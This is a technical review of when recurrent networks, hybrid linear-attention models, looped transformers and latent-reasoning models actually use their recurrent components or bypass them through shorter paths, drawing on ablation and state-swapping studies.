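A linear recurrent network can be rewritten as a pool of self-connected units that gives exactly the same outputs. The main exception is a network whose recurrent matrix has complex eigenvalues, which make activity rotate and require units that interact in pairs. Otherwise, connections between units add nothing to what a linear network can compute, so a task requires them only if it involves rotation or some nonlinear interaction between stored values.

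Khona and colleagues built Mod-Cog, a harder set of up to 132 tasks inspired by problems such as interval estimation, mental navigation and sequence generation. Self-connected units are not enough for these tasks. Khona and colleagues conclude that the tasks require *continuous attractor* dynamics, in which a network has an unbroken family of steady states and its activity can move along them, as when a bump of activity travels round a ring. The units in such a ring have to influence one another.

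The pool had no connections between its units, so its success on the original 20 tasks doesn't show that a fully connected network would leave such connections unused.

Such tasks aren't easy for every recurrent network. Soo and colleagues trained leaky networks on 16 tasks from the same family, with 1,500 to 2,500 time steps each. The networks learned to match categories across a delay in about 2,000 training steps. But they failed to reach the required performance within 40,000 training steps on two tasks that sound simpler. Both required holding one direction through a delay, then reporting that direction in one task and its opposite in the other. The self-connected pool learned its versions of both. The two studies also differ in leak, trial length and error measure, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of self-connections. It does fit the idea that networks learn to hold a memory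 in single units more easily than to sustain one across a leaky population.

### Mazes with and without a need for memory

Whether a maze requires memory depends on what the agent can sense. In a *Markov* task, the current input contains everything relevant to the next move. *Sparsity through evolutionary pruning prevents neuronal networks from overfitting* (2019) describes a maze of this kind, in which networks were free to develop recurrent connections. After 5,000 epochs, the best performers were simple feedforward networks, and 16 sparsely connected neurons were enough to navigate the maze. The paper attributes this to the Markov property of the task. Competition between gradients can't explain the networks' short paths, because an evolutionary procedure selected them.

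In *Partially recurrent neural networks maximize performance and minimize wiring*, Ghosh and Goodman (2025) trained networks to control an agent in grid mazes that do require some memory. At each step the agent reads noisy sensors that give clues about the shortest path, then moves in one of four directions or pauses. Ghosh and Goodman used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring.

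A network with input, hidden and output layers has nine possible sets of connections, since each layer can connect to itself and to the other two. Ghosh and Goodman always kept the connections from input to hidden and from hidden to output, and tried every combination of the other seven, which gives $2^7 = 128$ architectures. They trained 50 networks of each, 6,400 in all. They scored each network's fitness from 0, if it ended at the point furthest from the goal, to 1, if it took the shortest path.

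| Architecture | Median fitness |
|---|---|
| Feedforward only | 0.48 |
| Feedforward plus direct input-to-output weights | 0.49 |
| Larger feedforward network, with as many parameters as the fully connected one | 0.56 |
| Fully connected | 0.93 |
| The other 125 architectures | 0.91 to 0.93 |

Networks with only direct input-to-output weights were almost useless, and extra parameters helped only a little, because such networks retain nothing from earlier time steps.

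Of the seven optional sets of connections, all but the direct input-to-output weights create a loop, which lets activity stay within a layer or return to one it has already passed through. Only two of the 128 architectures therefore have no loop, and these are the two that failed. Any single loop was enough for a median fitness of at least 0.91.

The design includes 63 architectures that combine direct input-to-output weights with at least one loop, and all of them learned the task well. So a direct path does not stop a network from learning to use a loop when the task needs memory. But 62 of the successful architectures have no connections between hidden units, so their memory must involve the input or output layers. High fitness in a fully connected network therefore would not show that the hidden layer held the memory, even if the designer intended it to.

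Some architectures had advantages other than final fitness. Nineteen learned significantly faster than the fully connected network and nine were significantly more robust to sensor noise. To find out why, Ghosh and Goodman measured how strongly a network's outputs depend on its present and past inputs:

$$S(t,k) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial O_t}{\partial I_{t+k}} \right\rVert_F, \qquad M_k = \left\langle \frac{S(t,k)}{S(t,0)} \right\rangle.$$

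$O_t$ is the output at time $t$, and $I_{t+k}$ is the input at time $t+k$, where $k$ is zero or negative. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. *Input sensitivity* is the average of $S(t,0)$, the response to the current input. *Memory*, $M_k$, is the average ratio of the response to a past input to the response to the current input. In a feedforward network, $M_k$ is 0 for every past input.

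The fastest-learning architecture gave more weight to current inputs than to earlier ones, as the theory of competing paths suggests. The most robust architecture relied more on past inputs. Ghosh and Goodman call this a positive feedback strategy and note that it works in this particular set of mazes. Averaging over past inputs may also help, since the sensor noise was independent at each step. Most architectures fell between these two. Statistical models given either measure predicted a network's fitness, learning speed and robustness better than chance.

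The memory measure doesn't isolate the recurrent pathway, however. Consider a linear network with a direct weight $d$ and a recurrent unit whose contribution to the output starts at $g$ and shrinks by a factor $w$ at each step. If $d$ and $g$ are positive, its memory of an input $\ell$ steps back is

$$M_{-\ell} = \frac{g\, w^\ell}{d+g}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $w = 0.9$, the measured memory at a lag of five steps is 0.59 without a direct weight and 0.30 with a direct weight of 1, although the recurrent unit behaves identically in both cases. The measure can also miss switch-like memory. If a cue moves the network into one of two stable states, a slightly stronger or weaker cue leads to the same state, so the derivative is close to zero even though the output depends entirely on the cue.

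*Partial recurrence enables robust and efficient computation*, the full paper behind this work, adds that each pathway's effect depends on the task and the rest of the circuit. Direct input-to-output connections speed up learning in some tasks and architectures but not in others.

### A spiking network with little to remember

Zhu, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Task success in trained spiking neural network models*, studied recurrence in a more biologically detailed model, with 240 excitatory and 60 inhibitory units that communicate by brief spikes and connection probabilities taken from mouse cortex. The network receives spikes derived from a video of drifting dots, in which either 15% or 100% of the dots move in the same direction. It must report at every millisecond which of the two patterns is showing. In half of the trials, the pattern changes once, at a random time.

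The correct report depends only on the current pattern, so the network doesn't have to hold anything across a delay. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that feedforward networks without spikes can solve binary tasks. In their design, units that received input could not feed the output, so every signal had to cross at least one connection inside the recurrent layer. But this connection needn't be part of a loop. For example, the path from the input to an inhibitory unit, then to an excitatory unit and then to the output is purely feedforward.

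The spikes do make a small amount of memory useful. The network has 16 input channels, each firing about 0.18 spikes per millisecond, and the rates for the two patterns differ by about 0.02, so a single millisecond of input carries almost no information about the pattern. By a rough calculation from the published rates, an ideal observer would need about 100 ms of spikes to identify the pattern with 84% accuracy, assuming independent channels and steady rates. The units' time constant is 10 ms, so recurrent activity could help by averaging over a longer period.

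Zhu and colleagues tested the role of recurrence by removing all connections between excitatory units and preventing new ones from forming during training. The error fell from about 0.50 before training to 0.28 in the original networks and to 0.33 in the networks without these connections. The restricted networks achieved about three quarters of the original improvement. In a version with two output units, the error after training was 0.28 with the connections and 0.37 without them. These differences are statistically significant but smaller than the standard deviation of the results, which was 0.12 to 0.15.

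Excitatory-to-excitatory connections therefore help, but most of the learning doesn't depend on them. The restricted networks still had loops through their inhibitory units, so it remains uncertain how much the task requires recurrence. A network with no loops would be a better comparison.

Stronger connections after training are also not enough evidence that a network relies on them. The weights between excitatory units grew about tenfold during training on the task, but they grew by a similar factor when Zhu and colleagues trained networks only to reach a target firing rate. The pattern of inhibition is a better sign of task-related computation. After training on the task, inhibitory units connected about twice as strongly to units that preferred the opposite video pattern as to units that shared their preference. This difference did not appear after training on firing rate alone, or in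 networks without excitatory-to-excitatory connections.

### How far equally accurate networks differ

Researchers call the variety of mechanisms among equally accurate networks *solution degeneracy*. Turner and colleagues found it even in two-neuron networks with four weights and no input. They trained 10,000 of these networks to move from one specified state to another by a set time. Some settled at a steady state near the target, others cycled past it, and others passed through it before their activity died away.

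In a harder task, the network received two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", then had to wait for the same interval again before producing a "Go" pulse. Among 400 networks, four types of solution accounted for 93%. In one solution, Ready starts a countdown from the longest interval used in training, and Set moves the network to an earlier point on the same countdown. If Set comes too late, the network produces Go without it. This solution uses the recurrent connections, but it is a shortcut in the older sense of an unintended rule, because it relies on training intervals never exceeding a maximum. The architecture also affected which solutions were common. The most frequent type in networks of gated recurrent units, a kind of RNN that controls when its memory is updated, did not appear in any of the 400 ordinary RNNs.

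Other studies find much less variety. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* compares 40 ordinary RNNs per task, with ten random initializations at each of four initialization scales. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy input streams a context signal selected. All 40 networks stored the total as a position along a line of steady or nearly steady states, with one line for each context. Only networks trained with the paper's similarity penalty found a different mechanism, based on oscillations.

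The paper describes this as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to use as few low-dimensional structures as possible. This differs from a preference for short paths, because a line of steady states normally requires recurrence. However, such a line doesn't require interactions between units. A single linear unit with a self-weight of 1 has one, because it stays at whatever value it reaches. An analysis that looks only for steady states could therefore give similar results whether a memory is held by a population or by isolated units.

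Features of the task probably explain much of the disagreement about variety. Turner and colleagues suspect that tasks with a single common solution require an informative output throughout the trial, whereas their own tasks required one only at the end. In support of this, they found only quantitative differences between networks on a context-dependent integration task. The simplicity-bias paper's version of that task also requires the correct running total at every step, which leaves a network less freedom in how it reaches the final answer, and the networks in that paper converged.

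Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the question more systematically with 3,400 networks. They used four tasks, which were to remember the latest input on each channel, compare two pulses across a delay, generate sine waves and track position from movement. They measured degeneracy in three ways:

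- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors vary when trials or delays are twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how much the rules by which activity evolves differ between pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** how far apart two recurrent weight matrices are, once the units have been matched as closely as possible.

Harder tasks made networks more alike in behaviour and dynamics but less alike in their weights. This held when Huang and colleagues added input and output channels. It also held in the pulse-comparison task when they lengthened the delay, or required networks to output the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. The weights probably differed more because harder tasks move them further from their random starting values.

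Larger networks were more alike in their dynamics, weights and behaviour on unfamiliar trials, provided that the strength of feature learning (how much training reshapes a network's internal representations) stayed the same. Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weight matrices also made networks more alike on all three measures. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike, but made the weights and the behaviour on unfamiliar trials less alike.

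A longer delay or an additional required output can thus narrow the range of mechanisms that networks learn. Huang and colleagues did not test the conjecture about outputs throughout the trial, because their networks produced the additional outputs in parallel. A cleaner test would use a single task and vary only how often the network must give an informative answer during a trial.

### When is a memoryless path not enough?

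A memoryless path can compute only a function of the current input $u_t$. If $y_t$ is the correct output, the lowest mean squared error it can reach is

$$E_{\min} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_t \mid u_t)\big],$$

the variation in the correct output that remains once the current input is known. This is zero only if the current input always determines the answer. If two trials can present the same current input but require different outputs, a memoryless network must get at least one of them wrong.

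Whether the stimulus is still present therefore matters more than whether the task includes a delay. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) uses two versions of a direction task. In what it calls the memory version, the stimulus disappears and the network must wait a variable time for a cue to respond. The direction is no longer in the input, so a memoryless path can only guess it.

In the version the paper calls a delay task, the stimulus stays on and the network must respond a fixed time after it appears, without a cue. A memoryless path can supply the direction but not the timing, because the input is the same before and after the response is due. The network therefore has to track elapsed time but doesn't have to remember the stimulus, and with a cue at the moment of response it wouldn't have to track time either.

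Adding up evidence is a less clear-cut case because a memoryless path can often partly solve the task. An evidence task therefore tests for integration only if the individual samples are unreliable enough. Suppose the network must report the sign of a signal from noisy samples, and the signal is half as large as the standard deviation of the noise. The latest sample alone gives the right answer 69% of the time, while the sum of 25 independent samples gives it 99% of the time. If the signal is instead three times the standard deviation, one sample is right 99.9% of the time and integration can barely improve accuracy.

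A task that requires memory or integration may not require connections between units, since a linear unit with a self-weight of 1 can do both. But a pool of such units could not distinguish whether the first or the second of two pulses on the same channel was larger, because each unit stores only their sum, which is the same in either order. In a leaky network, the fading trace in each unit may also be enough to solve the task unless the delay is long compared with the time constant.

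A task that a memoryless network can solve cannot test whether another network uses recurrence. Before interpreting a recurrent model, researchers can check for this by training a feedforward network of similar size on the same task, as Ghosh and Goodman did. For a model of memory sustained by a population, a stricter control is a pool of self-connected units, which could solve the 20 standard tasks.

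## Do language models with recurrent components bypass them?

A hybrid language model can solve a task that requires memory without using its recurrent component, because attention can supply the memory. The recurrent component is nearly idle in some models that researchers converted from ordinary Transformers. Tests of several hybrids trained from scratch show that their recurrent components do matter, although some of what those components do requires no memory.

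### A recurrent state beside a sliding window

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Ordinary (softmax) attention compares the current query with the key of every earlier token and averages the values, giving more weight to closer matches. The model has to keep all those keys and values, so each new token takes more computation than the last.

Linear attention replaces the comparison with a product of feature vectors, $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$. The model can then keep running totals instead of individual tokens:

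$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\, v_t^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)^\top S_t}{\phi(q_t)^\top z_t}.$$

$S_t$ and $z_t$ form a recurrent state whose size does not depend on the length of the text. With 128 features and values of 128 numbers each, the state has 16,512 entries. Each step carries the previous state over unchanged, as a self-connected unit with a weight of 1 does, so old contributions do not fade. But they interfere with one another because they share the same limited space. Newer related models such as Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 add gates that can clear part of the state.

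Some hybrids limit softmax attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, write the output of a layer with both parts as

$$o_t = a \odot \mathrm{window}_t + b \odot \mathrm{linear}_t,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each part. In their own experiments both weights were one half, the window covered 64 tokens, and linear attention handled only the tokens that had left the window.

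The window provides a parallel short path in every layer, whereas $W_{dir}$ is a single matrix from input to output. How strongly the window connects two tokens depends on what they are. Each layer can pass information another 63 tokens, so stacked layers reach beyond a single window. A model with 32 layers, such as Mistral-7B, could in principle relay a cue across about 2,000 tokens without using the linear state.

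### Converted models that rely on the window

Training a large linear-attention model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups convert a trained Transformer. They replace the softmax in its attention layers, then train the result briefly to recover the lost performance. One such method, LoLCATs, first trains the feature map $\phi$ to make the hybrid's attention output match the original's, then fine-tunes small adjustments to the attention weights.

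Benfeghoul and colleagues applied LoLCATs to two models and tested a public LoLCATs version of a third. They switched off parts of the attention and measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B (public version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
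| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| First eight tokens only | 35.21 | 34.85 | not reported |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Guessing would score about 33%, since two of the benchmarks offer two options and the others usually offer four. Linear attention alone is therefore close to guessing in all three models, and removing it from the Mistral hybrid does not reduce its accuracy.

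The averages obscure losses in two Llama models. Llama3-8B lost 1.5 points without its linear part, mostly because its score on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, fell from 71.6% to 65.1%. The public Llama3.1 model lost 3.3 points on the knowledge test MMLU but gained more than that on another benchmark. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude at one point that such models rely exclusively on the window, which is slightly too strong for these two models.

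Earlier evaluations missed the problem because they reported one score for the whole hybrid. The converted Mistral model kept 96% of the original accuracy, which looked like a success for linear attention. (A model with no attention at all keeps 50% by this measure, because the measure doesn't subtract what guessing would achieve.)

The benchmarks also contained many short questions. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, all three original models scored exactly the same when a 64-token window replaced their full attention before any fine-tuning, presumably because the questions fit inside the window. If so, linear attention has no tokens to process, and scores on the benchmark don't show whether it works.

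The choice of benchmark matters in other hybrids too. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares models with different proportions of linear and full attention. Language-modelling performance stayed largely flat across the proportions, while recall scores rose with the share of full attention. An ordinary language benchmark would therefore have revealed little about which component the models relied on for recall.

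Benfeghoul and colleagues place most of the blame on the first training stage. LoLCATs minimises the squared difference between the original attention output and the combined output of the window and linear attention. To test this objective, they trained the feature map in three ways, without later fine-tuning, and then ran Mistral-7B on linear attention alone:

- Matching the original attention weights with linear attention alone gave an average of 46.94%.
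- Matching the original attention output with linear attention alone gave 47.23%.
- Matching the original output with the window and linear attention combined gave 35.41%, about one point above no attention.

A likely reason is that in the combined version the window already supplies much of the target, so linear attention trains only on what is left. In the other two versions, linear attention has to reproduce the whole target. The theory of parallel pathways describes this competition for a shared error.

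The objective is probably not the only cause. On Llama3.1-8B, linear attention scored no more than 1.4 points above no attention under any of the three objectives. Liger, another conversion method, trains on ordinary next-token prediction and has no stage that matches attention outputs. According to Benfeghoul and colleagues, its developers also found that the window alone did about as well as the full hybrid, while the recurrent part alone did far worse.

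### Hybrids trained from scratch

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small models whose developers had trained the recurrent and attention components together from the start. Qwen3.5-0.8B interleaves 18 Gated DeltaNet layers with six full-attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel in each of its 36 blocks. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

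| Model and measure | Intact | Without the recurrent part | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, MMLU | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5, perplexity | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Falcon-H1, perplexity | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Removing either component reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Removing the recurrent component affected perplexity much more than removing the other, the opposite of what one would expect if the model bypassed it.

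The Qwen3.5 figures are weaker evidence than they look. Switching off a layer also removes its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Most models would also fail after losing three quarters of their layers, whatever those layers did. Removing 18 random layers from Qwen3.5 gave about the same average accuracy across five benchmarks (19.9%) as removing the 18 recurrent ones (20.2%), and a higher perplexity.

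Falcon-H1 provides a cleaner test of the recurrent path because Borobia and colleagues could silence Mamba-2 and leave the attention and feed-forward parts of each block in place. Silencing Mamba-2 raised perplexity 53-fold, compared with about threefold for attention. Mamba-2 mattered most in the early blocks, since MMLU accuracy fell to 25.5% when they silenced it in the first third of the network but was still 53.8% when they silenced it in the last third.

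Even this doesn't show that the model depends on recurrent memory, since a recurrent layer also transforms the current token. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) separated these two functions. It gave hybrid models eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one full-attention layer.

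Silencing linear attention in the first block reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%. Accuracy returned to 100% when Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear map that processed each token separately, so nothing the block contributed to this task required memory. The block did more on ordinary text, where the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

A later block, just before the attention layer that first finds the right dictionary entry, did use its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and stopped before the last token. They copied the block's recurrent state from one prompt into the other and let the model finish. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the prompt that the state came from. Copying only the block's input at the last token never had this effect.

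The state therefore contains the key the model has to look up, and softmax attention retrieves the value. The model does use recurrence here, but the task requires little memory of it, because the prompt repeats the key just before the answer ("The value of mango is") and the state has to carry it across only a few tokens. The experiment does not show the recurrent state storing the dictionary itself, which is closer to what designers usually want from a compressed memory of a long text.

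Removing a component can also understate its role. When Zeng and colleagues silenced this later block in Qwen3.5-9B, the next attention layer almost stopped attending to the right entry, but attention layers after it recovered the answer and accuracy stayed at 100%. The smaller models had less redundancy, and accuracy dropped to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers.

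To test whether the block's recurrent computation mattered, Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding block in Granite4.0-1B with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to translate between the two models. Accuracy was 92% with the Qwen3.5 block, compared with 1% without any block. A map that processed each token separately reached only 24%, and the Qwen3.5 block with its linear attention disabled reached 28%. Unlike the first block, this one needed access to earlier tokens to work.

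### Why do some hybrids use both components?

Borobia and colleagues suggest that training both components together from the start makes a model rely on both. This fits the theory of competing pathways. In a conversion, softmax attention begins with weights that already work, while linear attention begins with an untrained feature map. When a model is trained from scratch, neither component has this advantage.

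However, the models also differ in size, type of recurrence, training time and layout. Most layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite have no softmax attention, so those layers can bring in information from earlier tokens only through the recurrent part. Every layer of the LoLCATs models has a softmax attention window. Layout can't be the whole explanation, though, because Falcon-H1 has attention in every block and still depends heavily on Mamba-2.

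Another experiment by Benfeghoul and colleagues provides the best-controlled evidence. They trained linear attention without the window to match the original attention weights, then added the window with no further training. The table compares this method with LoLCATs on the same base models.

| Model and recipe | Window and linear | Window only | Contribution of linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
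| Mistral-7B, LoLCATs | 65.48 | 65.56 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, window added afterwards | 66.02 | 61.66 | 4.4 |
| Llama3-8B, LoLCATs | 67.55 | 66.08 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-8B, window added afterwards | 67.91 | 61.83 | 6.1 |

Whether a hybrid uses its recurrent state can thus depend on the training recipe, even when the base model and the window stay the same. Joint fine-tuning tends to reduce that use. When Benfeghoul and colleagues fine-tuned the second kind of Llama3-8B hybrid with both parts active, linear attention contributed 3.0 points after one pass through the data and 1.7 after five. Switching off the window at random during fine-tuning kept the contribution larger.

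The Llama3-8B result also shows why testing linear attention alone can mislead. In the second recipe, linear attention alone scored 34.6%, about the same as no attention, yet adding it to the window raised the score by 6.1 points. Nearly three quarters of this gain came from HellaSwag. The gain may not all be due to remembered content, because Transformers often direct surplus attention to the first tokens of a text, and a window can malfunction simply because it has moved past them.

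### Models that repeat a block in depth

Some language models are recurrent across layers rather than across tokens. A *looped* model applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. Its designers hope that more passes will allow more steps of reasoning. The shortcut here is to compute the answer in a single pass, so that the other passes don't change it.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, ran into this while training such a model. It has a prelude $P$ that encodes the text $x$, a recurrent block $R$, and a coda $C$ that turns the final state into a prediction $p$:

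$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The first state, $s_0$, is random noise, and $r$ is the number of passes. Because every pass receives $e$, the text can reach the prediction through the last pass alone. The earlier passes affect the prediction only if the block's output depends on the state it receives.

The first large training run failed because the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second run, the model recovered from a similar collapse and kept learning, but its perplexity on held-out text was the same after 1 pass as after 32. Geiping and colleagues concluded that the model had learned early to ignore the incoming state. For the third run, they restored an earlier arrangement of the normalisation layers and lowered the learning rate, and the model began to improve with more passes. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear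 which was responsible.

The finished model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, it solved none of the problems with one pass through the block and 34.8% with 32, by the stricter of two scoring rules. One pass is an unfair test because training averaged about 32 passes and rarely stopped so early. A better comparison is with a matching model trained to run the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, that model solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The repeated passes clearly affect the answers, though the looped model also does far more computation per token.

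*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) reports a similar advantage for several looped models over a non-looped control. All of them scored higher than the control on GSM8K and a related test after training on the same 50 billion tokens.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, are more critical of Huginn. They conclude that it gains nothing from added depth, by criteria that include better accuracy on harder problems when the model runs for longer than it did in training. On a simple test of carrying digits, its accuracy fell from 69% with 8 passes to zero with 32 or more, because every input ended in the same wrong answer. The loop therefore affects the model's answers, but makes them worse. Their conclusion also seems too broad for the range of passes used in training, since Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from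 57% with 4 passes to 70% with 32.

Some of the small models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained themselves show a clear case of an idle loop. Their method feeds the problem into the block a second time before each update. Without this extra input, the block learned to return its state almost unchanged, so further passes had no effect, and the models solved at most 29% of problems at the difficulty levels they had trained on. With the full method, accuracy on Sudoku puzzles harder than any in training rose from 19% with the number of passes used in training to 34% with more passes.

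### When does a looped model settle its answer?

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read out the predictions of eight looped models after every pass. In six of them, 76–89% of the answer tokens were final after the first pass. In a seventh, LoopUS, 33% were final after one pass and 96% after two. Huginn was the only model whose answers settled gradually, with 33% of tokens final after the first pass and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes.

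The later passes improve answers, by an amount that varies a good deal between models, even though most of the loop could look redundant in seven of the eight. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), predictions after the first pass scored 4.0 to 23.7 points below the final ones on the average of seven benchmarks. Many tokens in a text are easy to predict, but a few hard ones can determine whether an answer is right. If each token independently has an 89% chance of being settled after one pass, a 20-token answer has only about a 10% chance of containing no later change.

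Extra passes don't always help. Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each pass predicted the next token of the prompt. The Ouro models, trained with four passes, did best after three or four and got worse when run for six. Versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning usually did best after one or two. The preferred token switched between passes about as often on hard mathematics problems as on easier ones, so there was little sign that the loops contributed more when a problem required it.

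A working loop can look like an unused one when tested with noise. Olszowiec and colleagues also added noise to the state at the start of the loop. Models that receive the prompt only once broke down when the noise was four times as large as the state, while models that receive it at every pass were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. These models are trained to reach the same answer from any starting state, so this robustness is intended. But a model that ignored its state altogether, like the one from Geiping and colleagues' second run, would pass the same test.

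During training, a model may also start to use the later passes only after the short route has learned what it can. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), each layer set its own number of passes, with no penalty for repeating. The number of passes began to rise only after prediction error had fallen to a level that was roughly the same in every configuration, and it rose more in later layers. The paper suggests that a model needs some competence in language before it can benefit from refinement. The results also fit the theory that shorter paths learn first, and they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

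### Reasoning steps that never become words

Latent reasoning models replace some written reasoning steps with hidden states, called *latent thoughts*, which they feed back as the next input. The model can still attend directly to the question when it produces the answer, so it can bypass the latent thoughts in the same way.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested two training methods, Coconut and CODI, on the small language model GPT-2, using school arithmetic and a task that involved following links in a graph. They also trained two controls. One replaced the fed-back states with learned tokens, which removed the recurrence. The other was a version of Coconut that sometimes drew training examples from a different stage of the curriculum. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the latent thoughts and after removing them.

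| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens, no recurrence | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut and CODI bypassed their latent thoughts on the graph task but depended on them in arithmetic. The control without recurrence did almost as well as Coconut on the graph task, so a model gains little from the feedback there. The control also reproduced the internal pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as a step-by-step search through the graph.

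On arithmetic, the mixed-stage version of Coconut did better without its latent thoughts. It had probably been trained to write out its steps and could do that instead. Ordinary Coconut had less training on prompts without latent thoughts, so some of its 28-point drop may reflect an unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a computation. Aswal and colleagues argue for measuring how much influence latent thoughts have rather than classifying them as used or unused, and the spread of results in the table supports this.

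Swapping latent thoughts between problems is a more specific test than deleting them, because it keeps the format of the input. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports this test for a model with six latent steps, on problems whose answer depends on one intermediate result. Inserting the hidden state from another problem at the first step changed the model's answer to that problem's answer in 80% of cases. This fell to 0.5% at the fifth step and zero at the sixth. The early steps passed on the intermediate result, with almost no contribution from the last ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that early latent thoughts mattered most, and that moving a whole sequence of them from one problem to another shifted the second problem's answer towards the first's.

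Other models fail this kind of test. *CALR* (2026) examines two that reason through latent codes derived from images of text. One scored about 53% normally and 51% with its codes deleted, so it was answering from the question alone. The other needed some latent states, but states from a different problem worked just as well. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that each of four models built to reason about pictures kept roughly the same accuracy with at least one type of uninformative token in place of its latent tokens.

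## How can a shortcut be detected from the connectivity?

Researchers can switch off or swap parts of a model to see which ones matter, but they first have to decide which parts to test. In a small recurrent network, they can use the connection weights to choose. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, so adding up the strengths of the paths of each length shows how much of the output could come from a route that skips the recurrent connections. This calculation is exact for a linear network, but for a nonlinear one it gives candidate routes that researchers still have to test experimentally.

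### Sorting the output by the age of its inputs

Without $\phi$ and the constants, an RNN's output is a sum over lags, as the cue task showed. Each step back in time adds one factor of $W_{rec}$, because $h_{t-1}$ reaches $h_t$ only through those weights. Collecting the weights at each lag into one matrix $K_\ell$ gives

$$o_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{t-1} K_\ell\, u_{t-\ell}, \qquad K_0 = W_{dir} + W_{out} W_{in}, \qquad K_\ell = W_{out} W_{rec}^{\,\ell} W_{in} \;\; (\ell \geq 1).$$

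Only $K_0$ contains no recurrent weights. It adds the two-hop path through shared units to any explicit input-to-output weights.

The matrices $K_\ell$ are easy to check by experiment. If one input receives a single pulse of size 1 and nothing follows, the output $\ell$ steps later is the column of $K_\ell$ for that input. Engineers call the sequence of these outputs the impulse response.

In an example with two hidden units, unit a receives the input and unit b feeds the output, both with weight 1. Each unit has a self-weight of 0.5, and a connection of weight 0.6 runs from a to b. At lag 0 the output receives nothing, because the signal takes one step to get from a to b. At lag 1 it receives 0.6. At lag 2 there are two paths, since the signal can stay in either a or b for the extra step, and each path contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. In general, the output receives $0.6\,\ell \times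 0.5^{\ell-1}$ at lag $\ell$.

Now let the output read unit a as well, with weight 1. This adds $0.5^\ell$ at each lag.

| Lag | Through b | Read directly from a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.3625 |

The shortcut appears at lag 0, where the total rises from 0 to 1 although no recurrent weight has changed. The new readout weight also adds to the totals at later lags, but only through a's self-connection.

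In any linear network, we can separate the effect of self-connections from that of connections between units. If $S$ is the diagonal part of $W_{rec}$, then $W_{out} S^\ell W_{in}$ is what unconnected units with the same self-weights would contribute at lag $\ell$. The rest of $K_\ell$ comes from paths that cross between units at least once. In the example, paths from a to b contribute 1.95 of the 2.89 total at lags 1 to 4. This split matters more than the size of $K_0$ to a designer who wants a population to sustain the memory.

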